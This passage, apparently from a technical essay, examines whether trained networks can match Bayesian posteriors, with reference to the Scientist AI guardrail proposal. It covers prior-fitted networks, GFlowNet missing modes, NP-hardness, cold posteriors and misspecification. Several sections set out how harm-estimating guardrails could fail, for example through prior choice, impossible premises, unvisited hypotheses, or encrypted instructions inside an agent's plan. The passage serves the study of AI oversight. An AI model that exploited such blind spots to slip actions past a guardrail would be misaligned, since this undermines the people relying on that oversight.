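Averaging over the posterior makes the answer unique, as it did with the two theories about a harmful action. If the two causal models have equal priors, the predicted chance of high pressure after the operator closes the valve is the average of 90% and 50%, which is 70%.

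### What the prior has to decide

The uniqueness comes from the prior. In many Bayesian problems, enough data outweigh the prior, but both models of the factory give the records the same probability, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior, however many days the records cover. With equal priors, the predicted chance of high pressure if the operator closes the valve is 70%. If the prior favours the second model by nine to one, it is 54%. A guardrail that blocked actions with more than a 60% chance of high pressure would therefore stop the operator from closing the valve under the first prior but not under the second.

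An experiment could settle the question. Suppose the operator closes the valve on ten days chosen at random, and the pressure is high on nine of them. This result is about 40 times more probable under the first model than under the second. The two predictions rise from 70% and 54% to 89% and 83%, so the choice of prior matters much less. A system that learned from scientific writing would benefit from the many experiments reported there. The prior matters most for actions that nobody has tried and that resemble no past experiment.

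Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that some causal models will remain indistinguishable. Their example is a pair of models, one in which a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true. That ambiguity is usually harmless, unlike the one in the factory. They require that, in the limit, the data become as informative about the causal model as everything observable could be. This still leaves any ambiguity that no observation could resolve.

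They also require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already governs some past event. This rules out the hypothesis that gravity will reverse in 2030, even though that hypothesis fits all the data so far. The requirement narrows the possible disagreements about unfamiliar situations, but it is an assumption.

Their preference for theories with short descriptions doesn't fully determine the prior, because a description's length depends on the language it is written in. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival in one language may be shorter in another. If the first model of the factory were ten bits longer, the predicted chance of high pressure would fall to 50.04%, and the warning would almost disappear.

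Ordinary training also favors some equally good solutions, because it reaches them more often than others. Reizinger and colleagues compare this inductive bias to a prior over models. A Bayesian system would at least have an explicit prior, so people could examine it and test how much an answer depends on it.

Also, the answer is unique only under the exact posterior. A network that approximates this posterior can train on only some queries, so two such networks could agree on those queries and differ on others, as the speech models did.

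### Queries with an impossible premise

No choice of prior settles a query with an impossible premise, such as the earlier one about rain if 7 is an even number. A correct probability Q for y, given the premise x, must satisfy

Q × P(x) = P(x and y),

and if x is impossible, both sides are zero whatever Q is. Bengio and colleagues worry, in their 2025 paper, that a system could use this freedom to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

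This makes one of their other safety measures harder to use. To keep a forecast from affecting events, they suggest asking what would happen if the system's answer were deleted before anyone read it. If that premise contradicts the training data, the answer is undefined. They propose having a second copy of the system check whether revealing the first copy's answer could cause harm.

The 2026 paper's formal requirement that the objective have exactly one best predictor can hold only if the permitted queries exclude impossible premises, which can be very hard to identify. For example, a query might begin, "If the smaller prime factor of this 600-digit number ends in 7". If the number is a product of two large primes, nobody knows a practical way to check that premise on an ordinary computer.

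A question with a very improbable premise still has a defined answer, but small errors can change it greatly. If P(x) is one in a billion and P(x and y) is 0.4 in a billion, the correct answer for P(y | x) is 0.4. An error of 0.3 in a billion in P(x and y) would move the answer to 0.1 or 0.7. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail could also reject queries whose premise has a probability below some small threshold, especially if harm could result. But detailed premises are improbable even when they are ordinary. Twenty independent details, each with even odds, have a joint probability of less than one in a million, so a strict threshold could reject a realistic question about a specific plan because it described the plan in full.

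## Can a network be trained to match a Bayesian posterior?

Averaging over the posterior gives one answer to questions that the data leave open, but calculating that average exactly is usually impossible. Bayes' rule divides by P(D), the probability of the data, which is a sum over every hypothesis:

P(D) = Σ P(D | h) P(h).

Each term is often easy to compute, but there are too many to sum. Suppose each hypothesis is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Three variables allow 25 graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need more than a century to score them all. If the hypotheses are computer programs, there are about 10³⁰ candidates with a length of 100 bits.

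Statisticians have two standard ways to avoid computing the sum. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves at random among hypotheses so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only the ratio of two hypotheses' posterior probabilities, in which P(D) cancels out, but it can be very slow and has to start again for every dataset. Variational inference searches distributions of some simple form for the closest match to the posterior. This is usually faster, but the posterior may not have that form. Amortized inference, the approach in the Scientist AI proposal, trains a network once instead of starting again for each dataset.

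### Prior-fitted networks

The network that learned from simulated coin throws was a small example of a general method. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, call the result a prior-data fitted network. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis h from the prior.
2. Use h to generate a dataset D and one extra example, with input x and output y.
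3. Show the network D and x, and adjust its weights to lower −log q(y | x, D), where q is its prediction.

After training, a user gives the network a real dataset and a new input, and it makes a prediction in a single pass without changing its weights.

This procedure never calculates a posterior, yet the posterior predictive is its optimum. Consider all the simulated cases in which the network sees one particular D and x. The chance of drawing h and then generating D from it is P(h)P(D | h), so among these cases each hypothesis occurs in proportion to its posterior probability. (This assumes that the choice of x doesn't depend on h.) The outputs in these cases therefore follow

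p(y | x, D) = Σ P(h | D) p(y | x, h),

which is the posterior predictive. Because log loss has its unique optimum at the true distribution of the outcomes, the network's expected loss is lowest only if q equals p for every D and x that the simulation can produce. Random sampling has thus replaced the impossible sum, provided that the network is flexible enough and training gets close to the optimum.

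Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over curves with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. In their example, the network's average predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match remained close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved as they trained on more simulated datasets. They then made properties such as the smoothness of the curves unknown, so there was no exact formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

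Trained networks have come close to trusted answers in other comparisons. *Universal priors* (2026) used a prior with only a few possible distributions, so that the exact Bayesian estimate was easy to calculate. The gap between the trained transformer's estimate and the exact one was small compared with the exact estimate's own error. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) trained a network to sample the unknown quantities in a statistical model instead of making predictions. Its samples closely resembled those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. These results are encouraging, but such checks are possible only on problems that another method can already solve.

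### Tables with a million rows

Prior-fitted networks have become widely used for predicting one column of a table from the others, for example a patient's diagnosis from test results. The best-known is TabPFN, whose second version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the company that develops it, describes a network trained only on synthetic tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed in September. The tables and the networks have both grown:

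| Version | Maximum rows | Parameters (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 220 million |

The TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Extra computation at prediction time also improves performance. A "thinking" mode of TabPFN-3 beat every model outside the family by more than 200 Elo points, equivalent to winning about three comparisons in four.

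On a harder benchmark, conventional neural networks tuned for each dataset still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables. They also did better when the test rows came from a later period or from an unseen group, such as a new hospital. However, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on such tasks when the tables had at most 100,000 rows.

These rankings are strong evidence that the method is useful, but weak evidence about how closely the networks match a posterior. Prior Labs changed both the network and the simulated tables between releases, so a better score may come from a prior that better resembles real tables. TabPFN-3 also averages its predictions over several versions of the same table, with the contents reordered and the columns transformed in different ways, which suggests that the match is still imperfect. If the prior treats all columns alike, the exact posterior gives the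 same prediction whatever their order, so averaging over column orders can help only because the network's approximation depends on the order.

### How the loss changes with compute

Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of compute with the family of priors held fixed. They trained 6,075 small networks, with at most about 550,000 parameters, using up to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations each. To the best results at each level of compute C they fitted

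L(C) = A/C^α + L₀,

where L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. They then trained 45 more networks with ten times the compute and compared the best results with the formula's predictions:

| Measure | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on synthetic tables (lower is better) | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Log loss on real tables (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| Ranking accuracy (ROC AUC) on real tables (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.877 |

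The prediction was almost exact for synthetic tables, but the log loss on real tables was higher than predicted. The posterior predictive minimizes the loss only on synthetic tables, because the real tables didn't come from the prior.

Even the synthetic result doesn't show how far the networks are from the posterior. Nobody knows what loss the exact posterior predictive would have on these tables, and L₀ could be higher than that loss if this kind of network can't represent the posterior predictive. Many of the test tables had more than 50 columns, while the networks behind the fit had trained on tables with at most 16. The synthetic loss therefore also depends on how well the networks predict on tables wider than those they trained on.

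Hog and colleagues also found that the best use of extra compute included training on larger simulated tables. Networks trained only on small tables fell behind as compute grew, but a fixed range of larger tables wasn't best at every budget either. So some of the extra compute goes to covering more kinds of query, and only the rest improves answers to the kinds already covered.

How long a network computes may matter more than how many parameters it has. *LoopICL* (2026) reports that a network that repeatedly applied a single block of layers matched much larger conventional networks on TabArena. This makes sense if the network is learning a repeatable inference procedure more than it is memorising facts.

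### Random programs as hypotheses

Bengio's proposal calls for a far broader prior than one over tables. The broadest in common use is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can calculate it exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the output of random programs written in a minimal programming language. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Networks of five kinds, each in three sizes, learned to predict each symbol from those before it. Larger networks generally had lower loss.

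The exact Solomonoff prediction was unavailable, so the team compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the exact predictor's loss. The prior gives a sequence at least as much probability as the weight of any one program that generates it, so a short generating program provides such a bound. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, but the bound is loose, so a network can beat it and still be far from the exact prediction.

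A narrower experiment in the same paper compared networks directly with an exact Bayes-optimal predictor. The data were sequences of zeros and ones in which each bit's probability depended on a varying number of earlier bits, and an algorithm called context tree weighting gives the optimal prediction for them. Every kind of network improved with size. On sequences of the length used in training, the largest transformer matched the optimal algorithm, as did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. On sequences four times as long, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did much better.

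Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they can't guarantee that their networks are universal predictors. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a low loss doesn't show that a network weights programs by their length. A prior over a restricted class of programs can still be valuable. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), which also trains on random computation, uses a known result that the mixture over such a class predicts as well as any program in it, up to a fixed penalty. But the guarantee holds for the exact mixture, which a trained network only approximates.

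Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much a small approximation error can worsen a network's predictions. Let η be the network's excess loss over the exact Bayesian mixture, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over the prior. If the true source of the data has prior weight w, the exact mixture's squared prediction errors sum to at most about log(1/w), however long the sequence. The network's total can be larger by an amount proportional to η/w, and Li and Teng prove that no better guarantee is possible. Averaged over all sources according to the prior, the extra error is only proportional to η.

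Their construction shows how the damage can be so large. Suppose a source always produces the same sequence, and the exact mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰). A second predictor agrees with the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,485 bits. This change adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, and the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On this source, however, the predictor's squared errors over those bits total more than 5,200. If the source's prior weight is also 2⁻²⁰, the exact mixture's total would be at most about 14.

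Li and Teng suggest generating extra training data for rare but important kinds of source. They prove that if no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error grows in proportion to Cη plus a term of order log C. For a prior-fitted network, generating some hypotheses more often also changes the prior, and therefore the posterior that the network learns.

### Sampling hypotheses with a GFlowNet

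A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, avoids this side effect because its developers can train it on any selection of hypotheses without changing the target. It also produces hypotheses, whereas a prior-fitted network normally produces only predictions. Bengio's 2024 proposal requires hypotheses because it involves searching for a plausible one that predicts harm.

A GFlowNet builds each hypothesis in a series of steps. To build a causal graph, for example, it starts with no arrows and adds them one at a time until it samples a stop action. It is trained to produce each finished hypothesis x with a probability proportional to a score R(x). For Bayesian inference, the score is prior times likelihood, R(x) = P(x)P(D | x), which can be computed without knowing P(D).

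Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a training loss that has become a popular default. A trajectory τ is a complete series of choices ending in x. Write P_F(τ) for the probability that the network makes those choices. The same graph can result from adding its arrows in different orders, so the method also uses P_B(τ | x), which divides one unit of probability among all the trajectories that end in x. If two orders lead to a graph, each might get one half. The network also learns a single number Z, and the loss is

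L(τ) = (log [Z P_F(τ) / (R(x) P_B(τ | x))])².

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then Z P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x) for all of them. Add up both sides over all the trajectories that end in x. The P_F terms add up to P(x), which here means the network's total probability of producing x, and the P_B terms add up to 1, so

Z P(x) = R(x).

The network's probabilities over all hypotheses total 1, so Z equals the sum of all the scores, which is P(D). The network therefore produces x with probability R(x)/P(D), the exact posterior probability of x. It has also learned P(D), a sum that is impractical to compute directly.

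Every solution produces the finished hypotheses with the same probabilities, so all solutions give the same predictions. They can differ in how they divide probability among the trajectories that construct each hypothesis. Fixing P_B in advance makes the solution unique.

Suppose that there are only three hypotheses, and that the network picks one in a single step, so P_B is always 1:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Score R | Posterior |
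|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 50% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 25% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 25% |

An untrained network might pick each hypothesis a third of the time and start with Z = 0.06, so Z P(x) is 0.02 for all three. The loss is zero for B and C, although their probabilities are wrong, because the error in Z cancels the error in the probabilities. For A the loss is (log 0.5)², or 0.48, so a training step on A raises both Z and the probability of A. This creates errors on B and C, which later steps correct. All three losses are zero only when Z is 0.08 and the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%.

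### The hypothesis that the network never draws

Zero loss on every trajectory is a much stronger condition than zero loss on the trajectories that training happens to visit. Suppose that the network gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third, leaving one in a million for C, and that Z is 0.06:

| Hypothesis | Network's probability | Z P(x) | Score R | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
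| B | 33.3% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001% | 0.00000006 | 0.02 | 162 |

C is a missing mode. The network has learned the posterior that would be correct if C didn't exist, and its value of Z is the sum of the other two scores. If training uses only hypotheses that the network itself generates, 100,000 draws have about a 10% chance of including C at least once. Until C is drawn, the measured loss is practically zero, so training doesn't correct the error.

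Training more easily corrects the opposite error, where a network gives too much probability to a bad hypothesis, because the network will draw that hypothesis often and each draw produces a loss. Prior-fitted networks avoid the problem of rarely drawing a hypothesis they underrate, since their training cases come from the prior and not from the network. In the example, one simulated dataset in ten would come from C.

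With only three hypotheses, an untrained network would draw C almost at once. A network becomes likely to miss modes when there are too many hypotheses to visit and the good ones are far apart. The remedy is off-policy training, which uses hypotheses from a source other than the network's current choices. If one draw in ten came from a generator that picked A, B and C equally often, C would appear on average once in every 30 draws, each time with a loss of 162 until training began to correct the error. The optimum would stay the same, because the exact posterior has zero loss on every hypothesis, however often it is drawn.

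Uniform exploration works for three hypotheses but not for 10¹⁸. Common alternatives add noise to the network's choices, replay hypotheses found earlier, or search near good ones. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, point out that these methods mostly find modes close to those the network already knows. They trained a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, to generate cases on which the main network has a high loss. The Teacher's reward weights errors 20 times as heavily when the main network gives a hypothesis too little probability. This made training more efficient and found more of the modes in tests on an artificial exploration problem, two continuous sampling tasks and four biochemical tasks. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) instead chooses training cases by sampling from many plausible versions of the network's policy,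 and reports faster convergence in two domains.

The Teacher can identify a region that neither network has visited, but only if the region fits patterns in the errors found so far. Both networks may miss a hypothesis that is unlike any already found. For such cases, Bengio also suggested making the AI's hypotheses readable so that people could inspect them.

### How much does a low loss guarantee?

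Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, put a number on the importance of coverage. They bound the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the posterior, added up in both directions:

total divergence ≤ c √(2KL̄),

where L̄ is half the average loss, c is at most 2 for trajectory balance, and K measures coverage. K is large if training rarely visits the trajectories on which the network and the posterior disagree most.

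In the example with C missing, the average loss over the network's own draws is 0.00016. But half of the disagreement concerns C, which makes up a millionth of the draws, so K is 0.5/0.000001, or 500,000. The bound is 4.5 nats, and the actual divergence is 3.2. If the three hypotheses had been drawn equally often and the average loss had been the same, K could not have exceeded 1.5, and the divergence would have been at most about 0.03 nats.

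Hu and colleagues also prove that training converges, which does not follow from the optimum being unique. With good coverage and some technical conditions on the network, the expected divergence falls toward a remainder that depends on what the network can't represent. The excess over that remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T training steps, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it.

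Good coverage is hard to achieve when there are many hypotheses. If training drew uniformly from the 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs on ten variables, and half of the disagreement concerned a single graph, K would be about 2 × 10¹⁸. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly finds that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the target. In practice, networks can do far better than these worst cases by learning patterns that many hypotheses share, but the theorems don't quantify the improvement.

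The experiments have been small compared with what a Scientist AI would have to do. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) trained a GFlowNet to sample causal graphs and found that it closely approximated the exact posterior on smaller graphs, where the comparison was possible. Whitammer and colleagues tested trajectory balance on artificial grids, molecules and sequences. A Scientist AI would have to sample theories about the world in general. Nobody could list all of those theories, let alone check the network's probabilities against the exact ones.

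### Overconfident posteriors

Scientists have more experience with a related method, simulation-based inference, in which a network estimates a simulator's settings from its output. An astronomer might use it to infer the mass of a distant object from simulated images. Researchers can check the network's confidence simply by drawing settings at random from the prior, simulating an observation, and having the network output a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true value.

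Joeri Hermans and colleagues applied checks of this kind in 2021 and found that every method they tested could produce overconfident posteriors, whose ranges were too narrow. Averaging several separately trained networks made the results more reliable but didn't guarantee that the ranges were wide enough. If a guardrail uses a range that is too narrow, that range may exclude the settings under which an action does harm.

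This check can detect a network that is overconfident on average over the prior. Passing it doesn't show that the posterior is right for the real dataset being analyzed, and a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass.

### Some posteriors are hard even to approximate

Better training can't remove every obstacle, because some posteriors are NP-hard to compute, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to many problems in scheduling, design and logic. All known methods for NP-hard problems take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general networks of linked variables is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended this to approximate inference in 1993.

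A short construction shows why an approximation doesn't help. Take any logical puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns. Let a hypothesis consist of an answer to each unknown, 20 spare bits and a switch, all set by tossing fair coins. The data consist of one observation, that an alarm has sounded. The alarm sounds in two situations:

- The switch is on and the answers solve the puzzle, whatever the spare bits are.
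- The switch is off, every answer is "no" and all the spare bits are zero.

If the puzzle has no solution, the switch must be off, so the posterior probability that it is on is 0. If the puzzle has a solution, at least 2²⁰ equally probable hypotheses have the switch on and only one has it off, so the probability is above 0.999999. We could therefore use a predictor that was always within 0.4 of the posterior to determine whether a given puzzle of this kind has a solution.

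This result concerns the worst case. Computers solve many large puzzles quickly because real puzzles tend to have structure, and the posteriors that matter in practice may have it too. But the result qualifies the claim that only compute limits the training of an inference machine. For some queries, the compute required may double with each additional unknown, so a thousandfold increase in compute would allow only about ten more unknowns.

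Encryption is a practical example. Suppose an agent's plan includes a long encrypted instruction that only one key would turn into readable text. The exact posterior would put nearly all its probability on the correct meaning. If the cipher is sound, no feasible amount of training or calculation would let a network find that meaning, so a guardrail would have to treat the plan's harm as impossible to estimate.

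## Is a closer match to the posterior always an improvement?

A network that matched a posterior exactly could still predict badly. Bayes' rule guarantees that no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive, but only if hypotheses are true as often as the prior implies. A programmer can ensure this in a simulation, but with real data the prior may be poor or every hypothesis may be wrong, and then a less exact match can give better predictions.

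### Sampling a network's weights

The most direct test treats each setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis about how images relate to labels. Under the usual prior, every weight is probably close to zero. Researchers normally approximate the posterior predictive using little compute, so they can't tell whether a bad result comes from the posterior or from the approximation.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed most of this doubt by using far more compute. They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable settings lie lower, and records its position after each long slide. Their main network had 20 layers and sorted small photographs into ten classes. They drew 720 samples on 512 specialised chips, which took as much computation as 60 million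 passes through the training images. They trained an ordinary network with 500 passes. By a standard measure, separate runs agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, though no test can prove that such sampling has found every probable region.

They compared the result with methods that use less compute. Langevin sampling adds random noise to ordinary training steps, and mean-field approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. The corrupted images had 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five intensities.

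| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same top answer as near-exact sampling, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between separate runs) |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field approximation | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

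On ordinary images, near-exact sampling gave the best accuracy and log loss. Its calibration was good but somewhat underconfident, and the ensemble of 50 networks and the mean-field approximation were better calibrated. The single network was very overconfident. On corrupted images, near-exact sampling did no better than a single network and much worse than the approximations that need less compute. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian method's good performance on corrupted images may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

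Newer results support the view that a closer match to the posterior improves accuracy on familiar data. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble on the small ionosphere dataset. An ensemble sampled from the posterior, starting from one trained network, was 94.4% accurate. An ensemble of 8,000 separately trained networks was 91.5% accurate, despite using nearly 1,000 times as much compute.

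### Weights that the data never constrain

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the failure on corrupted images. Under covariate shift, the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. The network multiplies each of these pixels by a weight, so the product is zero whatever the weight is. The data therefore provide no information about these weights, and the posterior for them is the same as the prior. Each sample from the posterior gives them random values.

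This does no harm while the corners stay black. Suppose a neuron takes input from 100 such pixels, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If corruption turns all these pixels white, recorded as 1, the neuron receives the sum of 100 random weights, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. This can swamp the signal from the digit. Ordinary training with weight decay avoids the problem by shrinking these weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corners.

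Averaging over samples doesn't fix this, because most of the sampled networks individually do badly on such inputs. In one test with heavy noise, an ordinary network was nearly 60% accurate, while a single network sampled from the posterior was about 20% accurate.

The same thing happens with any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant throughout the training data. This is why noise, which disturbs such patterns, did more harm than rotating or shifting the image. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the near-exact posterior of the 20-layer network was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single trained network. Part of the answer depended on the prior because the training data did not determine it, as with the factory records that could not be used to tell two causal models apart.

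In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training inputs never vary. With this prior, the posterior's accuracy on shifted data was competitive with an ensemble of trained networks in most tests, but it still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. The hypotheses included a good solution, since the single network had found it, but the posterior gave too much weight to others that fitted the training images equally well.

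### Sharpened posteriors

If the exact posterior gave the best possible average, deliberately distorting it should make predictions worse. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They raised the posterior over weights w to a power set by a temperature T:

P_T(w | D) ∝ [P(D | w) P(w)]^(1/T).

At a temperature of T = 1, the posterior is exact. A "cold" posterior has a lower temperature and concentrates more on the most probable parameter settings. With T = 0.1, every training example counts as if it had appeared ten times, and the prior narrows correspondingly. For a 20-layer image classifier, temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better accuracy and log loss. Even at T = 0.0001, the cold posterior beat both the exact posterior and a single trained network. A network that classified film reviews did best at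 temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues used a sampler that needs less compute than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so they checked it on artificial data generated from the prior. T = 1 worked best on this data, as the theory requires, and the two samplers agreed. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. Each network they drew at random from it put images of every kind into just a few classes, which is not what anyone expects of an image classifier.

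Using their code, Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image. They tested two ways of rescaling the signals inside the network, called batch normalisation and filter response normalisation:

| Rescaling method | Data augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
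| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped only when the training data was augmented. A plausible reason is that the altered copies supply extra evidence that isn't counted in the posterior, and cooling makes up for this by giving the data more weight. In a near-exact experiment on film reviews without augmentation, T = 1 (no cooling) gave the best accuracy and log loss.

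But augmentation is only one of several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation, the selection and cleaning of a dataset, can make labels more reliable than the likelihood assumes, but *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this explains only part of the effect. Cooling also helped in *Priors Matter* (2025), where a Bayesian system learned to play simple video games by trial and error. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the effect arises only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data less closely than it should.

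A poor approximation to the posterior can also explain why cooling helps. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation. The choice among four families of prior mattered little, but the choice of method mattered a lot. Cooling helped mean-field methods a great deal and ensemble-based methods much less. They cite a proof-of-concept from earlier in 2026 in which a mean-field approximation made predictions too uncertain and cooling partly corrected this.

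A closer match to the posterior would be an improvement if cooling compensates for a bad approximation, because a better approximation would remove the need for cooling. But if cooling compensates for a prior or likelihood that doesn't suit the data, a closer match could be worse, because it would reproduce that flaw more accurately.

### Few training tasks or many

The experiments so far concern posteriors over a network's own weights. A network can instead learn to output the posterior predictive for a set of hypotheses outside the network, as prior-fitted networks do and as the Scientist AI's inference machine would. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the training data cover only some of the hypotheses that matter.

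Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a target. The target was the sum of the eight inputs, each multiplied by its matching hidden number, plus some noise. The network had to predict each target from the examples before it. During training, the hidden lists came from a fixed collection of M tasks, but the inputs and noise were always new.

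Two ideal predictors are easy to calculate here. The narrow predictor is the Bayesian answer for someone who knows the task is one of the M in the collection, and it is the unique optimum of the training objective. The broad predictor, known as ridge regression, is the Bayesian answer for someone who thinks any list of numbers is possible, with small numbers more likely.

Suppose that each task is a line whose slope is the only hidden number. The training tasks have slopes of 1 and 4, and a new task has a slope of 2. After enough examples, the narrow predictor puts nearly all its probability on a slope of 1, the nearer of its two options, while the broad predictor's estimate approaches 2.

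With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the narrow predictor, so it did well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to differ from the narrow predictor and did better on new tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data per task moved it towards the narrow predictor. Above that threshold, more data per task moved it towards the broad predictor, even though the narrow one would have had a lower training loss. Training a smaller network for four times as long did not change its threshold.

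So above the threshold, the network solved new tasks because it had not reached its optimum. Making a small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, so it needed a more varied collection of tasks before it learned the broad solution. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

### Longer training can undo a general solution

Below the threshold, a network can learn the broad solution first and then lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a two-layer transformer and nearly the same tasks. With very few training tasks, the network learned the narrow predictor directly. With between 16 and 128, its error on new tasks fell towards that of the broad predictor, then rose as the network specialised. With 362 or more, it approached the broad predictor and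 stayed close to it.

Ordinary overfitting can't explain the rise, because the network never saw the same sequence twice. It was getting better at its training objective, which rewarded knowing which tasks were in the collection. That knowledge makes predictions worse on any other task.

But if the narrow solution has a lower loss, it is less obvious why the network would learn the broad one at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training balances loss against complexity, and they borrow a formula from Bayesian statistics. For n observations, the log-odds of a simple solution against a more complex one are approximately

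(extra complexity) × log n − (reduction in loss) × n,

where both brackets describe the complex solution relative to the simple one. Suppose that the complex solution has 20 more units of complexity and a loss that is lower by 0.01. The simple solution is favoured until n reaches about 20,000. After that, the term proportional to n dominates and the complex solution wins.

Their measurements fit this account. The estimated complexity of the narrow solution rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the broad solution at about the point where the temporary phase appeared. But the formula describes Bayesian inference with growing amounts of data, and applying it to training is an analogy. It also implies that networks should always reach the narrow solution eventually, but those above the threshold never did, and Carroll and colleagues don't explain why.

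### When no hypothesis is true

The narrow predictor is misspecified on every new task, because none of its hypotheses is true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews how a posterior behaves in this situation. Under standard conditions, it concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth as data accumulate. It becomes as concentrated as it would if that hypothesis were true, but its credible intervals contain the best value less often than they should, and collecting more data generally doesn't fix this.

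Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, with equal priors. Before any throws, the average prediction is 50%, which is correct. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. A result of 55 heads and 45 tails in 100 throws is quite ordinary, and it makes the odds 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The posterior now puts almost all its weight on a false hypothesis, and the expected log loss has risen from 0.693 to 0.916 nats. Later throws may shift almost all the weight to the other hypothesis.

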